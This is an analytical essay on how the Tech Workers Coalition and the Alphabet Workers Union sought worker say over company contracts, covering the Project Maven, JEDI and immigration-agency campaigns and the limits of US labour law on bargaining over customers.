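# The Tech Workers Coalition, the Alphabet Workers Union and workers' say over company contracts

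## The two organizations and the kinds of say workers can have

The Tech Workers Coalition (the Coalition) is a volunteer network of technology workers and labour organizers that began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2014. From 2017 its members campaigned against technology companies' contracts with the US military and immigration authorities. About 500 Google workers announced the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) in January 2021. AWU is open to employees and contract workers of Google's parent company in the US and Canada, and belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a large North American union. AWU's stated goal, which the Coalition reproduced on its *Worker power in the tech industry* page in January 2021, was "to create a democratic process for workers to wield decision-making power".

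People in both organizations want workers to have a say over contracts, meaning some way to affect which customers and uses their company accepts. A say can be permission to complain about a deal or the power to stop one, and a company can allow complaints without giving workers any power to stop the deal.

### The Coalition

Rachel Melendes and Matt Schaefer founded the Coalition out of conversations about labour and inequality in their industry, according to Tan and Redwine (2026), both longtime members, in *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)*. Melendes had been a contract cafeteria worker at a technology firm before she became an organizer for Unite Here, a service workers' union. Schaefer was a software engineer. They held that cafeteria workers and content moderators are as much "tech workers" as programmers are, and that programmers, however well paid, are workers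 whose interests differ from management's.

At first this meant helping service staff unionize. In 2017 the cafeteria workers at Facebook, formally employed by a catering contractor, were trying to join the union Unite Here. Coalition members who were engineers at Facebook handed out bilingual flyers, asked awkward questions at company meetings and helped sign people up after their shifts. About five hundred workers had joined by June, and they unionized a month later.

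The 2016 US presidential election turned the Coalition's attention to what the engineers themselves were building. Tarnoff, in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, dates much of the change to 14 December 2016, when the heads of several technology companies met Donald Trump, whom many of their employees had opposed. Trump had promised a registry of Muslims and faster deportations, and someone would have to write the software for both. Nearly 3,000 people in the industry signed the Never Again pledge, a promise not to build databases that sort people by race, religion or national origin. The pledge left open how signatories could stop an employer from building one anyway. The Coalition proposed collective action at work, and newcomers began to fill its meetings.

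On 18 January 2017 the Coalition protested outside the headquarters of Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software US immigration agents already used. Estimates of the crowd range from about fifty in Palo Alto Online to roughly sixty in BuzzFeed News' *Palantir Tried To Placate Protesters With Free Philz Coffee* and about seventy in Tarnoff's account. The protesters wanted Palantir to disclose how it would prevent abuse of two government data systems it had helped to build, and to dismantle them if it could not. Palantir's chief executive had already said the company would not build a Muslim registry if asked, and on the day of the protest the company put out free coffee. Tarnoff lists Facebook, Google, Intel, Cisco and Stripe among the employers represented in the crowd, but not Palantir. One of the organizers told BuzzFeed News, "We want to send a message to employees." The protesters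 were pressing Palantir from outside, in the hope that its own engineers would do the same from within.

By the summer of 2018, the Tech Workers Coalition had become a resource for workers who wanted "more say in what their employers build and who they work with" (KQED, *In a Direct Challenge to Their Employers, Tech Workers Begin to Organize*). It had no central organizer, and it still has very little hierarchy. Being a member means turning up to meetings. The Portland chapter has its own bylaws, and the Bay Area chapter restarted in 2024 after a few quiet years. Levi (2026), a member who published advice on the Coalition's website in *Corporate Targets for Tech Worker Activism Against ICE*, warned readers that the perspective was not that of the Coalition as a whole.

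The Coalition describes itself as "not a union" and does not bargain with anyone. Any influence it has comes through members who act inside their own companies. JS Tan, for example, was organizing at Microsoft and first met like-minded colleagues on the Coalition's Slack, a group-messaging service, because Microsoft was too compartmentalized for them to find each other at work. Tan and Redwine write that many participants in the 2018 campaigns were members. This is probably true, but it does not show how much the Coalition itself contributed to those campaigns.

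### The contracts in dispute

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to make computers pick out objects in military video, including drone footage. Officials explained in the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that the programme was meant to help because analysts had millions of hours of imagery to get through. In September 2017, Google signed a contract to work on it.

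JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, was a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion to a single supplier. Microsoft won it in October 2019 and the Pentagon cancelled it in July 2021, according to *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, a briefing from CSIS, a Washington policy institute.

The immigration contracts were smaller and more varied. Microsoft had a $19.4 million cloud contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, while Salesforce sold Customs and Border Protection (CBP) human-resources software and tools for managing border activities (Meyer, 2018, *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities*). Workers were still disputing such contracts in February 2026, when more than 900 Google employees petitioned the company to cut its ties with both agencies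 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts*).

### Five grades of say

It helps to sort the demands by what staff could insist on if management would rather not listen.

- Being heard: staff can object to a contract, and management may ignore them.
- Being informed: staff learn what they are building, for whom and for what use.
- A right to refuse: a worker can decline a project on ethical grounds without punishment, and the project itself may go on.
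- Consultation: management must ask staff, or their representatives, before it decides. It still decides alone.
- Joint decision: management must negotiate with staff over the contract, or cannot sign it without their consent. Bargaining is the weaker form, since an employer who has to negotiate does not have to agree.

Salesforce is a clear example of workers being heard. More than 650 employees asked the chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider the CBP contract. He replied in a memo, called the separation of migrant families immoral, and rejected the request, as Fortune (2018) reported.

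Being informed may seem too weak to count as a say, but the other grades depend on it, because an engineer can't sensibly refuse a project if she can't find out what it is. The Google employees (2018) who wanted the company to drop Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, distinguished being informed from having a say when they wrote, "We deserve to know what we're building and we deserve a say". In an earlier letter about Dragonfly, which Gizmodo published, Google staff complained that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work. Microsoft's staff had a related problem with the ICE contract. A vice president told them that it covered things like mail, calendars and document storage, and had nothing to do with facial recognition. But Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* pointed out that the company's own announcement,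 months before, had advertised facial recognition as a benefit to the agency.

The best example of consultation is another demand from the earlier Dragonfly letter. The signatories wanted "an ethics review that includes rank and file employee representatives", with an ombudsperson to oversee it, according to The Intercept (2018). The representatives would have had a formal place in the process, but this would have been joint decision only if the review could block a project.

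Whistleblowing differs from having a say in a company's decisions. The Tech Worker Handbook, a resource guide for employees who are weighing whether to come forward, describes whistleblowing as an individual's decision to speak up in order to improve a situation for others. A whistleblower reveals what a company is doing, and a regulator, a court or the public may then act on it. Having a say means taking part in the company's decision itself, so a company could fully protect its whistleblowers without ever consulting its staff about its customers.

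### Three hard cases

If executives have already signed a contract, a staff meeting where anyone may object to the customer only lets workers be heard. The same meeting would be consultation if management had to hold it while the deal was still open. Google in 2017 shows how much the timing matters. Tarnoff describes a company with thousands of internal mailing lists, where employees openly challenged their leaders. Yet management tried to keep the Maven contract quiet. By the time employees found out about it, others had already made the decision, and complaints through official channels got nowhere.

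The Christian Science Monitor's *Silicon Valley employees increasingly push companies on ethics* reported that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Maven, and that in June 2018 the company announced it would not renew the contract. The signatories had a lot of influence, but they had only the same right as the Salesforce employees whom Benioff turned down, which was to write a letter. Had Google refused, it would have broken no promise to consult them, and their success gave them no formal role in decisions about the next contract. Shortly after winning, one of the Maven organizers told Tarnoff that "Workers have no say." That was accurate as a description of what staff could insist on, even though they had just changed the company's mind.

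The difference matters in practice because management can prepare for the next petition. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Alberta, finds that worker successes have become increasingly rare, partly because companies retaliate more and partly because some contracts now have clauses preventing cancellation under pressure from workers. A company would find it harder to sign away a right that its staff held under a law or a union agreement than to sign away its own freedom to cancel.

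In the remaining case, an engineer who objects to a military project moves to another team while her colleagues finish the work. Microsoft offered roughly this in *Technology and the US military* (2018), saying that it would support employees who wanted a different project "for whatever reason" and that there were often open jobs elsewhere. Because an opening wasn't guaranteed, this falls a little short of a right to refuse. Even a guaranteed transfer would only clear the engineer's conscience, which matters to her, and the customer would still get the same product.

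At a Coalition meeting in July 2018, a man at the back said that if workers didn't build it, no one would, and KQED's *The Latest Tech 'Disruption'* reports that the crowd murmured in agreement. The Coalition's slogan at the time was "Tech Won't Build It". Whether he was right depends on how many workers refuse. If one does, someone else does the work, but if many people who are expensive to replace refuse at once, they might stop it. Tarnoff thinks software engineers had some leverage of this kind because managers feared bad morale. This pressure comes from acting together, so a transfer policy may even weaken it by moving the workers most likely to organize off the project one at a time.

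### The Tech Worker Bill of Rights

The Tech Workers Coalition's *The Tech Worker Bill of Rights*, dated 16 December 2020, lists principles under seven headings. One of its drafters said in Anthropologizing's *A Tech Workers’ Bill of Rights* (2021) that they hoped it would be a tool for workers who want to control the conditions of their labour. The bill's endorsers included CODE-CWA, the CWA's organizing campaign in the technology industry.

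The clause relevant to contracts, headed Representation, begins with a broad demand that staff get "a meaningful say in business decisions", including those about the company's ethics and strategy. Two sentences later, the drafters define this say as "the protected right to individually and collectively raise concerns" about products, or their intended uses, that workers consider unethical. This is a right to be heard, and a fairly strong one, because it covers groups as well as individuals and requires only the worker's own "considered view" of what is unethical. But management has no duty to reply, or to wait before signing a contract.

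One could read the right to raise concerns as a minimum, with the "meaningful say" remaining a broader demand. The preamble supports this reading, since the drafters call it vital there that workers gain the ability to shape the products they build. However, none of the seven clauses contains a procedure for doing so.

Under Empowerment, the drafters ask for considerably more. They say that changes should not come solely from the top, and that workers should have "meaningful input" and a place in the discussions. This describes consultation and hints at joint decision-making, but only over working conditions. The word "contracts" appears at the end of a list that includes working hours, paid time off and benefits, so it almost certainly means employment contracts. As written, the text would give staff a stronger claim to discuss a change in office hours than a sale to the Pentagon.

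The Accountability clause would help keep workers informed by giving them full transparency about hiring, pay, promotions and layoffs, but it doesn't mention customers or what they do with the product. The Freedom clause supports being heard by forbidding retaliation against people who dissent or organize. It also includes "job security in the face of disagreement", the closest the document comes to a right to refuse. But disagreeing with a project is different from declining to work on it, and it is surprising that the drafters, the people behind "Tech Won't Build It", never say that workers may decline.

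The other three clauses give workers no say over contracts. The equity clause covers discrimination and harassment, and the fairness clause covers pay and some transparency over promotions. The safety clause would let people who feel unsafe in the office work remotely where possible, which is a kind of refusal, but of a workplace rather than a project. It would also curb non-disclosure agreements that silence victims or hide unsafe conditions, which is closer to whistleblower protection.

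The drafters called the text a first iteration and wrote it for warehouse workers and delivery drivers as well as engineers, so it may be unfair to expect a worked-out procedure for reviewing military sales. Still, at least one endorser, the Office and Professional Employees International Union, wanted to "hardcode these protections in legally binding contracts" (OPEIU, 2021). The union's technology local presented the document in January 2021. An employer who signed the Representation clause as written could honour the right it spells out by letting staff object to a contract without punishing them, and could still deliver the product on time.

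## Pressure without a formal role: Maven, JEDI and the ICE contracts

Staff who have no formal role in choosing customers can still make a contract more trouble than it is worth. The campaigners of 2018 rarely spelled out why this should work, but their reasoning seems to have rested on four premises:

- The company depends on engineers who are hard to replace.
- Those engineers can act together.
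- Bad publicity is costly.
- The company can afford to drop the contract.

If all of these are true, even executives who see nothing wrong with a contract have a reason to drop it. The more the company would lose by dropping it, the more trouble its staff must be able to cause. Jane McAlevey, a labour organizer and scholar, held that "high concession costs require high power", and *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to technology companies.

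### Project Maven

Google's employees tried the official channels first. An organizer whom Tarnoff interviewed under the pseudonym Kim said that people from several parts of the company objected as soon as Google signed the Maven contract in September 2017. They raised their concerns internally and with Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business. The human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed the concerns. Within a couple of months the objectors saw that they were getting nowhere, so they described the project on Google's internal social network, where a great many colleagues agreed with them. Greene insisted that the work was strictly for non-offensive purposes, and many employees challenged her in the comments.

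The objectors then helped write an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. About 100 people signed on the first night, and a thousand within the following day. At a company-wide meeting that day, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this sort of work asked what voice employees had besides the question-and-answer session. As Kim remembered it, Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied, "Letting you ask that question is the voice that you have", and added that very few companies would allow even that.

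Kim thought Brin was right about other companies. Brin had also accurately described what Google's staff were entitled to, which was to be heard. But almost everyone found the remark tone deaf, and it helped the organizers a good deal. Another five or six hundred people signed that day and a thousand more the next, and the total eventually passed 4,000.

After that, the campaign continued mostly without central direction. One group kept a list of colleagues who had resigned over Maven. Another got people to submit questions about it to every company-wide meeting and vote them up so that executives had to answer. A third made jokes about the project every day on Google's internal meme generator, and executives began using the memes to gauge discontent. Management responded mainly by holding more meetings, including three two-hour sessions, for the American, European and Asian offices, that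 anyone could join. Google had held the contract for months by then, and an employee of thirteen years asked the executives, "Why didn't you ask us what we thought?"

Executives also lost employees' trust over the size of the deal. Greene had told staff it was worth only $9 million. Internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, and its sales staff expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. Greene later conceded in an internal note, "I did not always have accurate information". Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported that she had held back the correction because she expected someone to leak it. Kim believed that exposing the false statements hurt management as much as anything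 else the campaigners did.

On 1 June 2018, the day after The Intercept published the emails, Greene told cloud staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract. The organizers were astonished. Some had been losing heart after months of work with little sign of progress.

### Why Google gave way

The premise about publicity has the best evidence. Greene told the meeting on 1 June that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report excerpted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Executives had worried about bad publicity from the beginning. In the leaked emails, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, called the subject "red meat to the media". Google had taken the work through another contractor, ECS Federal,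 on terms that prevented press releases without mutual consent. This secrecy made the eventual publicity worse, because staff could complain about the concealment as well as the drones.

It is less clear that Google's engineers were hard to replace. The best evidence that they were is the "Group of Nine", cloud engineers who refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to win sensitive military work. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the company's top technical executive postponed the feature, while another said that the engineers got its scope reduced. But the feature was not very difficult to build, and Bloomberg News noted that Google could easily have found other people to do it. Boag and colleagues suggest that managers did not want to alienate or bypass such influential engineers. That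 seems right, but this leverage is weaker than being hard to replace, because managers may worry less about upsetting valued staff once hiring gets easier.

The employees also did not act together on the scale that a strike would need. The 4,000 signatories were roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff, and about a dozen people resigned. The petition did not stop the work, but it was large enough to keep journalists interested and to show executives that the problem would not go away by itself.

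Google also stood to lose little revenue by giving up Maven. Its parent company had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017, so even $250 million a year would have been around 0.2 per cent of that. The larger loss was strategic, because the sales team saw Maven as a way into the much bigger JEDI cloud contract. Giving up one project still left Google able to bid for future work, and it kept bidding.

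### The Coalition's part

The Coalition's most visible contribution was a petition, *Tech should not be in the business of war*, which it opened to workers across the industry in April 2018. The signatories wanted Google to break its Pentagon contract, and their own employers, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, to stay out of "the business of war". They also called on their peers to adopt binding ethical standards for AI. The petition had 100 signatures within about a day, but only 332 when it closed on 1 June.

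That is far fewer than the 4,000 inside Google. Kim mentioned the petition as outside support, but said that an open letter by academics, which gave the campaigners expert backing, had "a massive effect". On the day of the announcement, the Tech Workers Coalition's newsletter *Issue 2* mainly credited Google's workers and listed the Coalition's petition as one effort among several. The petition page, however, claimed the result as a victory for "employees of the tech industry".

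The petition may have been more useful for recruiting. Its page warned signatories that the Coalition might contact them based on where they worked, so each signature could give the Coalition a lead inside another company. Individual Coalition members may also have done much more within Google than the petition suggests. On the available evidence, though, Google would probably have made the same decision without the petition.

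### What the Maven campaign won

Google let the contract run until March 2019. Kim wanted the company to cancel it immediately and call it a mistake, but Google did neither. Accounts also differed on what Greene had promised. According to an organizer's email to the petition's signatories, reported by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, she said that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". But people with knowledge of the decision told The Intercept (2018) that the company had not committed to forgoing other military AI contracts.

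The campaigners had ended Google's AI work on Maven, but the company did not leave the project entirely. In March 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and use Google's ordinary cloud computing service for some of it. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier, according to The Intercept (2019).

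The more lasting result was a policy, the *AI Principles*, which Google published in June 2018. It listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Executives had told the protesters that they were drafting such rules, but it is hard to believe they would have published them when they did without the protest.

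For a while the principles gave staff a standard to hold management to, but no part in applying it. Executives decided what counted as a weapon, and the document included the caveat that "this list may evolve". Management could therefore withdraw the pledge without asking anyone, as it did in February 2025.

Some employees saw the weakness of this arrangement within months. After learning of Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China, two of them wrote in an email that organizing against one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" (quoted in Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). Opposing Maven had taken months of unpaid effort by people with full-time jobs, and the organizing had to start again from the beginning for the next dispute.

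### JEDI

Google announced on 8 October 2018 that it would not bid for JEDI. ITPro's *Google drops out of $10bn Pentagon cloud project* quoted a spokesman who gave two reasons: the company "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with its AI principles, and parts of the work were outside its government certifications. CRN's *Google Withdraws From JEDI Bidding, Criticizes Military Decision For Single Cloud Vendor* reported that Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier, and said it would have bid for portions of the contract if the Pentagon had divided it.

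The Coalition rejected this account. It argued that Google had spent considerable money and executive time courting military officials, and had "only dropped out due to sustained employee pressure", as CircleID's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon’s $10B Cloud Competition* reported. Google did court them, and the leaked Maven emails support that part of the argument. But this shows only that Google had once wanted the contract, and it could still have dropped out because it later expected to lose.

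Google was unlikely to win the JEDI contract. Amazon and Microsoft already had the federal security approval for holding sensitive data, while Google had only the level below. People familiar with government purchasing told CRN that the Pentagon seemed to have written its requirements with Amazon in mind. Google therefore had little to lose by withdrawing, and could look principled by doing so.

The explanation from the AI principles is harder to assess. Two days later, Edwards (2018) reported remarks by Aileen Black, a Google executive, that the company was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon cloud contracts open to several suppliers. If the worry was about what the military would do with Google's computers, splitting the contract among suppliers would not remove it, although Google could have chosen which portions to bid for. The timing is also odd. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion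 Pentagon Cloud Contract*, noted that nobody had explained why the company decided four days before the deadline. Google must have known about its missing certifications for months.

These explanations overlap more than either side admitted. The principles existed largely because staff had protested. Staff may also have contributed to the lack of certifications, since the Group of Nine had delayed or reduced a feature that mattered for this kind of work, and cloud staff had said internally that Maven was speeding up the approvals. Employee pressure probably contributed to the withdrawal, but the Coalition's claim that it was the only reason is very hard to defend.

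Workers at the other bidders had less success. An open letter in the name of Microsoft employees ended with the demand "Microsoft, don't bid on JEDI", but it appeared hours after bids were due, and Microsoft had already submitted one. The letter did not state how many people supported it. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company could not verify the letter's authenticity but always encouraged employees to share their views, according to Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract*. At Amazon, Jeff Bezos publicly reaffirmed that the company would pursue the contract. Employees there answered in a statement, reprinted in the Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 22*, that they would not "silently build technology to oppress and kill people", but Amazon, like Microsoft, continued to pursue the contract.

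Kim answered the objection that someone else will always build it by arguing that a refusal at one company encourages workers at the next. The letters support this, since both groups cited the Google workers as an example. But although protest spread to other companies, those companies did not follow Google in giving up the contract. After Google withdrew, the Pentagon still had other bidders, including Amazon and the eventual winner, Microsoft.

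After a long legal fight over the award of JEDI to Microsoft, the Pentagon cancelled the contract and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth up to $9 billion. In December 2022 it divided the new contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google, which had withdrawn from the JEDI competition in 2018, became a supplier under the multi-supplier terms it had asked for then. This makes the commercial explanation for its withdrawal more plausible, though policy and management changed in the intervening four years.

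### The immigration contracts

The campaigns against the immigration agencies began in the same summer as the Maven decision, and the organizers used much the same methods. Microsoft employees wrote to their chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the company's contract with ICE, and Salesforce employees petitioned Benioff over CBP. At Amazon, about 500 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police and stop hosting Palantir and other partners that helped ICE. In 2019 hundreds of employees at GitHub, a code-sharing service that Microsoft owns, called on it to end a contract with ICE, and more than 700 outside developers supported them.

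Levi, the Coalition member who wrote about these campaigns in February 2026, concluded that they "had no effect on corporate policy". He was speaking for himself, but as a member of the movement he had no obvious reason to understate its effect.

The comparison with Maven suggests that publicity doesn't decide these cases. Family separation at the border was among the biggest news stories of 2018, so Microsoft and Salesforce had plenty of bad press. Microsoft's ICE contract was only slightly larger than Google's initial share of Maven, so on paper Microsoft could afford to lose it.

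Levi's explanation is that executives weighed the cost differently. They told staff that their "hands are tied" because cancelling an ICE contract could lose them all their US government business. He questions how realistic this was but thinks it discouraged many campaigners. Google's experience partly supports his doubt, since it gave up Maven and still won Pentagon work later. The executives' argument has since become more plausible. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the AI company Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in 2026, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Executives at other companies can now cite this example, though Anthropic challenged its treatment in court.

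Levi gives two further reasons. Many campaigners believed that technology companies' professed liberal values were sincere, so they made polite requests when, he thinks, they needed to apply pressure. But Levi thinks the campaigns dried up mainly because Trump left office in 2021, although Biden continued the deportations. This shows a weakness of relying on public anger, because a contract can last for years and a company only has to wait until people are angry about something else.

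He proposes targeting ICE's private suppliers. A cloud company might refuse to drop ICE but agree to drop Palantir, because its executives could not claim that this put all their government contracts at risk. He also lists firms that run deportation flights and private prisons. This is a sensible way to make it easier for companies to give in, but it is not entirely new. Amazon employees asked the company to drop Palantir in 2018, and a group of them asked again in 2019, arguing that Palantir was violating the terms of Amazon's cloud service. The concession that Boag and colleagues record at Amazon was on facial recognition instead. The company suspended police use of the technology in June 2020, after years of research and campaigning and then mass protests over the murder of George Floyd.

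New letters were circulating as Levi wrote, with over a thousand signatories at Google and over a thousand at Salesforce by his count. The only management response he describes is that executives, from what he had heard, were again saying their hands were tied. The clearest win he mentions came from outside the large technology companies, when Avelo, a small commercial airline, dropped its ICE contract in January 2026 after protests.

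Levi writes that the failed campaigns still contributed to a legacy of organizing that was important to later efforts, including union campaigns and Palestine activism. Some statistical evidence supports the link with labour organizing. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that social activism at a technology company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. They argue that campaigning together creates solidarity among staff and conflict with management, and that both push professionals towards labour organizing.

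### Why successes became rarer

Boag and colleagues had noticed by 2022 that the early methods were becoming less effective. They classified 150 actions up to 2021 that the curators of an archive of technology workers' protests had tagged as concerning ethics. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. No strike involved a majority of a company's workers. Some early campaigns, especially in 2017 and 2018, had won with the support of a vocal 1 to 3 per cent of staff. Companies then learned that if workers did nothing beyond an open letter, they could wait out the bad press.

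Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, reached a similar conclusion from different material. He searched an archive of US newspapers for articles about workers at Google and Microsoft, up to March 2025. Of the 11,859 articles he found, 154 were relevant, and from these he identified 153 actions. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each accounted for 22 per cent of the actions, and lawsuits for 16 per cent. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common motive, at 28 per cent, while anti-war and pro-Palestinian causes together made up 14 per cent. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined.

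These figures cover how often workers acted and why, but not how often they won, so Abdalla's claim that successes have become rarer rests on his reading of particular cases. He acknowledges that the decline in actions could partly reflect what newspapers chose to print, and only about 40 per cent of the actions overlapped with those in the archive that Boag and colleagues used. Still, his claim fits the cases here, and two sets of researchers with different data came to much the same view.

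The two changes that Abdalla blames, more retaliation and contract clauses against cancellation, weaken different premises. Retaliation makes it harder for staff to act together. A clause makes the contract harder to drop, because an executive who wants to give in must break an agreement with the customer. Abdalla relies on a 2024 news report for his claim about the clauses and did not examine the contracts himself, so his study cannot show how common they are.

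Conditions were very different by 2026, when Google agreed to supply AI for classified military work. About a thousand employees signed a letter against the agreement, and management told staff that the company "proudly" worked with the military. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position, and that the company had shut down many of the mailing lists and the internal social network on which the Maven campaign had spread. Google could also point to rivals that had accepted similar terms. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said many colleagues did not know about the deal.

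Workers who were never hard to replace had even less leverage. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) includes an interview with a data worker who felt powerless after realizing that the data they had labelled might have helped to train AI weapons. Contract workers like this one are among the people the Coalition was founded to include, but the theory behind the 2018 campaigns is of little use to them unless colleagues with more leverage join in.

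Boag and colleagues recommend building towards majority strikes, or organizing small specialist teams whose work a company cannot easily do without. Abdalla argues for a "radical flank", a more confrontational wing whose demands would make moderate campaigners look reasonable, though he admits that research on whether this helps is mixed. He also asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had protested to compare 37 possible actions, and five completed a full set of comparisons. Among the forms of protest, they rated strikes and disruptive workplace protests as both the most effective and the most dangerous to participants.

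## What kind of union the Alphabet Workers Union is and what it can bargain over

By the end of 2019, some of Google's organizers had decided that petitions and walkouts were no longer enough. They had won concessions in 2018, including on Maven, but management had since locked down internal forums, hired anti-union consultants and fired several activists. The organizers also had to start over with each incident, "relearning old lessons", as the Alphabet Workers Union says in its history of its founding.

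### The founding

In November 2018, thousands of Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The organizers then formed committees at individual offices and met for weekly lunches. A year after the walkout, Google fired four activists, whom colleagues called the Thanksgiving Four. Some organizers approached the Communications Workers of America, and in January 2020 they met its representatives to plan a union. The lunches moved online during the pandemic, and the organizers worked in secret for about a year before announcing the Alphabet Workers Union on 4 January 2021.

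Petitions continued to fail in the meantime. In 2020, more than a thousand workers asked Google to stop selling technology to police departments. According to the union, management replied that the work was consistent with the company's AI principles, which the Maven protests had helped bring about.

In its mission statement, AWU promised to "control what we work on and how it is used", which is a demand for joint decision-making. But the founders' reasons for choosing a union, given in the Alphabet Workers Union's *Meet CWA*, were mostly practical. They wanted elected leaders, pooled money for when volunteer labour ran out, and time to plan ahead. Eidelson (2021) reported in *Google employees unionize, escalating tension with management* that AWU would collect dues and pay organizing staff. A permanent organization doesn't by itself give workers any part in Google's decisions.

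### How many members it has

The early membership figures differ, probably because people were joining quickly. Eidelson reported more than 200 members on the day of the announcement, and other early counts were between 400 and 500. The union passed 700 members within about a week, and Fortune (2021) put it at around 800 a month after the launch. The latest public figure appears to be 1,200, from October 2022.

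Alphabet then had nearly 187,000 employees, and AWU's membership was equivalent to about 0.6 per cent of that number. This overstates the union's share of the workforce, because many members are contract workers, who have outnumbered Alphabet's own employees since 2018, according to Fortune (2023). With contract workers included, the share falls to about 0.3 per cent. It is higher in the US and Canada, the only countries where AWU recruits. Even so, more than three times as many people signed the Maven petition as had joined the union by 2022.

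### Why the founders chose a minority union

A US union usually gains recognition through an election. Workers define a group with similar jobs, and if at least 30 per cent of the group sign up in support, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector labour law, holds a vote. If the union wins a majority, the employer must bargain with it.

AWU had no realistic chance of winning such a vote across Google. An election would also have divided its members, since contract workers are employed by many suppliers and would normally have to vote separately from Google's engineers. As a minority union, AWU could admit all of them from the first day. CWA already had experience with minority unions, for example among university employees in Tennessee who, unlike Google's engineers, have no legal right to bargain.

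Google, however, has no duty to bargain with AWU over its engineers. Kara Silverstein, Google's director of people operations, responded to the launch by saying that the company would "continue engaging directly with all our employees", in effect declining to go through a union. A month later, Fortune reported that AWU wasn't seeking collective bargaining with Alphabet.

A minority union can still help its members. AWU filed its first legal complaint on behalf of Shannon Wait, a contract worker at a Google data centre whom management had suspended after she posted a message about conditions there. She was allowed back within about a week. Joining AWU gives a Google engineer better-organized colleagues, but no new right to a say in the company's choice of customers.

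### What US law protects, and what an employer must discuss

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. If a company violates this protection, the NLRB can order it to reinstate workers with back pay, but can't impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable (Fortune, 2025).

*Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) is the leading case on how far this protection extends beyond the workplace. Employees of a paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter that opposed an anti-union clause in the Texas constitution and criticized a presidential veto of a minimum wage increase. The Supreme Court held that the law protected them even though their employer controlled neither matter, but added that some causes are too weakly connected to workers' interests as employees to be protected.

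An earlier case is more worrying for workers who want to criticize their employer's product. In *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953), technicians in a labour dispute with their television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The Court allowed the station to fire them for disloyalty. An engineer who objects to a military customer is therefore safer if she connects her objection to her own working conditions.

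The duty to bargain is narrower and covers only the mandatory subjects, which are "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court held that either side may propose other lawful terms, known as permissive subjects, but may not make them a condition of agreement. A union can't lawfully strike to force an employer to accept such a term.

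Two later cases deal with business decisions. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), a company had replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. The Court held that the company should have bargained first. Justice Potter Stewart agreed, but wrote separately that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control". His examples included product design and sales.

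*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) is closer to AWU's problem because it concerned a customer. A cleaning company stopped working for a nursing home after a disagreement over its fee, and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on the cleaners but not over the decision to stop. If a company can drop a customer without bargaining even when workers lose their jobs, it is hard to see why it would have to bargain before taking one on when nobody does.

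The law may protect workers who protest about an issue even if their employer has no duty to negotiate over it. The Eastex employees, for example, could campaign about the minimum wage although the company could not have settled the matter with them.

### If Google signed a Pentagon contract

Suppose that AWU had won recognition for Google's cloud engineers, and that Google then signed a contract with the Pentagon. On the principles above, the duty to bargain would probably divide like this:

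| Matter | Would Google have to bargain? |
|---|---|
| Whether to sign the contract | Almost certainly not |
| Which military uses the contract allows | Probably not |
| How Google reassigns engineers to the project | Yes |
| Workload and hours on the project | Yes |
| Background checks on staff | Probably |
| Discipline for engineers who refuse the work | Yes |

If Google had to bargain over an issue and the two sides reached a genuine deadlock, it could impose its final offer. The union could ask for information it needed to bargain, such as staffing plans, which might reveal something about the project. It would have a much weaker claim to know how the military intended to use the product.

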